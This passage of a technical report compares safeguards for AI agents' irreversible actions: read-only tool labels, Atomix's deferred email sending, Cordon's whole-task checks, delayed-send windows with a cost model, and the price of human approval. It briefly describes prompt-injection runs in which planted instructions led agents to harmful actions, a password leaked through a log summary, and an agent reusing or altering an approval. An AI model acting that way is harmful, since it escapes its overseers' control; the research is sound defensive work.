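It is safer to treat a tool as harmless only if its developer has labelled it read-only. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, already has such a label. In the study's data, the label matched the draft rating for 280 of the 292 tools that carried it, and ten of the other 12 were rated R4. The harness can hold back calls to any tool that has neither the label nor a counteracting action, or ask a person first. This avoids the "unprint" problem as long as someone labels the print command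 once.

### Holding effects back until the plan is settled

Compensation starts after the outside world has changed. The alternative is to delay an irreversible action until the agent has finished everything that could still make it wrong. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, do this by treating each kind of action differently. For the trade fair, their system would work as follows:

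1. The agent books the flight and the hotel. Atomix lets both calls through at once, because it can cancel them later.
2. The agent asks to send the email. Atomix stores the message and tells the agent that it is in a queue.
3. When all the calls have returned, the harness declares the group of actions complete, and nobody can add to it.
4. Atomix waits until earlier work on the same bookings by other agents has finished, and checks that nothing the agent relied on has changed.
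5. If everything is in order, it sends the email. If a booking has failed, it deletes the message and cancels the other bookings.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with a workflow that ended by sending an email. In 500 trials, they cancelled the workflow for reasons such as a failed tool or a timeout, so no email should have gone out.

| Method | Emails sent by mistake |
| --- | --- |
| No protection | 500 of 500 |
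| Saga with compensation | 400 of 500 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and trying again | 200 of 500 |
| Atomix | 0 of 500 |
| Atomix with the email tool in the wrong class | 300 of 500 |

In another 500 trials where the email was correct, every method sent it. Two older techniques also stopped all the mistaken emails once the researchers had adapted them to the email tool. The protection therefore comes from holding the message back, which other systems can also do. Atomix needed 17 lines of code per tool, compared with 30 and 50 for the older techniques.

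The paper describes the overhead as microseconds per call, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to reply. The recipient waits longer, because the email goes out only when the whole group of actions is complete. The agent receives a placeholder instead of a real reply. If the agent needs the organisers' answer before it can book a hotel, the harness has to release the email first, and the booking has to go in a later group.

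Atomix can still fail when a group contains two irreversible actions, because it performs them one after the other and the second can fail after the first has happened. Lost replies can also cause failures. In one test, 10% of tool calls took effect but returned an error to the agent. Of 30 retail tasks, 30% ended cleanly without protection, compared with 63% with Atomix and 57% with restoring a checkpoint and trying again. With so few tasks, the difference between Atomix and checkpoint restoration is too small to show which works better.

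### What it costs to check the whole task

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds back file changes as well as messages and checks them together before anything becomes final. This can catch problems that no single step reveals. For example, an agent may leak a password by reading a log that contains it, summarising the log and sending the summary to colleagues. Cordon records which results each message came from, so it can block the message even if the password appears in a different form.

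The researchers timed Cordon on 45 workflows, each of which included a risky action:

| Run | Average time | Tokens for all 45 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without Cordon | 25.55 s | 1.89 million |
| Cordon, approving every risky action | 31.35 s | 1.36 million |
| Cordon, rejecting risky actions | 23.64 s | 1.42 million |

The average task took 23% longer with approval and 7% less time with rejection, because the agent stopped before finishing the work. These workflows aren't typical, so an operator shouldn't expect ordinary tasks to get faster. Cordon's own share of the running time, excluding approval waits, is a better guide. It was 22% to 23%, which implies that Cordon added about 30% to the time taken by the model, the agent and its tools.

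Much of this may come from the prototype's design. The prototype copies the working folder before each command, so larger projects take longer. Undoing local changes took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, but that figure doesn't cover messages Cordon has already released. After a crash, Cordon resends a message only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. If it can't tell whether the attempt failed, it leaves the decision to a person.

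Cordon stopped the risky action in all 45 workflows, while checks modelled on existing defences stopped it in 14. Chen and colleagues designed both the system and the workflows, so the result probably overstates how well Cordon works. On small sets of ordinary tasks from two benchmarks, agents succeeded about as often with Cordon as without it, but the paper doesn't report how long those tasks took.

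### How long to delay a message

A delayed-send window is a simpler precaution. The harness holds each message for a fixed time, such as two minutes, before sending it. It deletes the message if someone cancels it or if the agent rolls back to a checkpoint from before the message was written. The queue of held messages must be outside the sandbox so that a crash doesn't erase it. The exposed delay is usually zero because the agent can keep working, but the recipient has to wait.

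The benefit depends on how quickly someone notices a mistake. Suppose that:

- p is the chance that a message is wrong.
- a is the share of wrong messages that anyone would notice at all.
- τ is the average time it takes to notice one.
- w is the length of the window.

If the chance of noticing stays constant over time, the window stops a share a(1 − e^(−w/τ)) of the wrong messages. Let H be the harm from one wrong message, expressed as the number of seconds of delay that would be equally bad. The net benefit per message is then

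p × a × (1 − e^(−w/τ)) × H − w

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best window:

w = τ × ln(p × a × H / τ)

Suppose 2% of messages are wrong, someone would notice half of those, and noticing takes two minutes on average. Holding each message for a window in which it can be cancelled is then worthwhile only if a wrong message does more harm than a delay of about 3 hours and 20 minutes. If it does as much harm as a full day's delay, the best window is about four minutes.

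The next table applies the same assumptions to 1,000 messages, 20 of which are wrong. The assumption for human approval is that each message waits five minutes for a reviewer, who spends 20 seconds reading it and catches three quarters of the mistakes.

| Precaution | Wrong messages stopped | Total waiting time | Waiting per mistake stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30-second window | 2.2 | 8 hours | 3.8 hours |
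| 2-minute window | 6.3 | 33 hours | 5.3 hours |
| 10-minute window | 9.9 | 167 hours | 17 hours |
| Human approval | 15 | 89 hours | 5.9 hours |

The ten-minute window is the worst choice here because it stops fewer mistakes than approval and makes recipients wait longer. Most mistakes that anyone would notice are noticed within a few minutes, so waiting the full ten stops few more. Unlike the windows, approval takes 5.6 hours of the reviewer's time, which costs $333 at an assumed $60 an hour, or $22 for each mistake stopped.

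### What human approval costs

The burden of approval depends on how often the harness requests it. *Can You Undo It?* estimated this from 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary tasks. It also used 29 runs in which someone had planted malicious instructions in the agent's data and the researchers could identify the harmful action.

| When the harness asks | Requests per ordinary run | Harmful actions it would ask about |
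| --- | --- | --- |
| Before actions rated as severe | 0.90 | 9 of 29 |
| Before any action that changes something | 1.57 | 18 of 29 |
| According to the class, with the check on outgoing data | 1.57 | 29 of 29 |

The last two rules trigger approval requests almost equally often, but the class-based rule covers 11 more harmful actions. All 11 depend on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. The recordings can't show whether a person would have refused the action, so the last column is an upper limit on the harm that approval could prevent.

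At 1.57 requests per run and five minutes per answer, approval would add about eight minutes to each run. If each request takes 20 seconds to read, the reviewer's time would cost about 52 cents per run, more than 30 times the price of the sandbox in the earlier example. The harness can pause the sandbox during the wait, which reduces the bill but not the delay. The figures for Cordon imply a shorter wait of 12 to 13 seconds per approval, but approvals in that test followed fixed rules, so a busy person would probably take longer.

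An operator can reduce the number of requests by approving some costs in advance. The study suggests a budget for R2 actions. If the web shop's owner allowed up to $100 in cancellation fees, the agent could book the hotel without asking. Emails and publications would still need approval, or at least a delay.

An approval should cover one specific action and expire after a set time. Otherwise the agent could change the recipient after the owner has agreed, or reuse the approval. For this reason, Cordon ties each approval to a particular action and destination.

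The harness must also make sure an approval takes effect only once. Khan had several processes resume the same paused run at once, as could happen if two servers both receive the owner's answer. In 36 of 40 test conditions, every process carried out the approved action, so one approval could have led to several payments. The problem disappeared when each process had to claim the approval in a shared database first, because only one claim could succeed.
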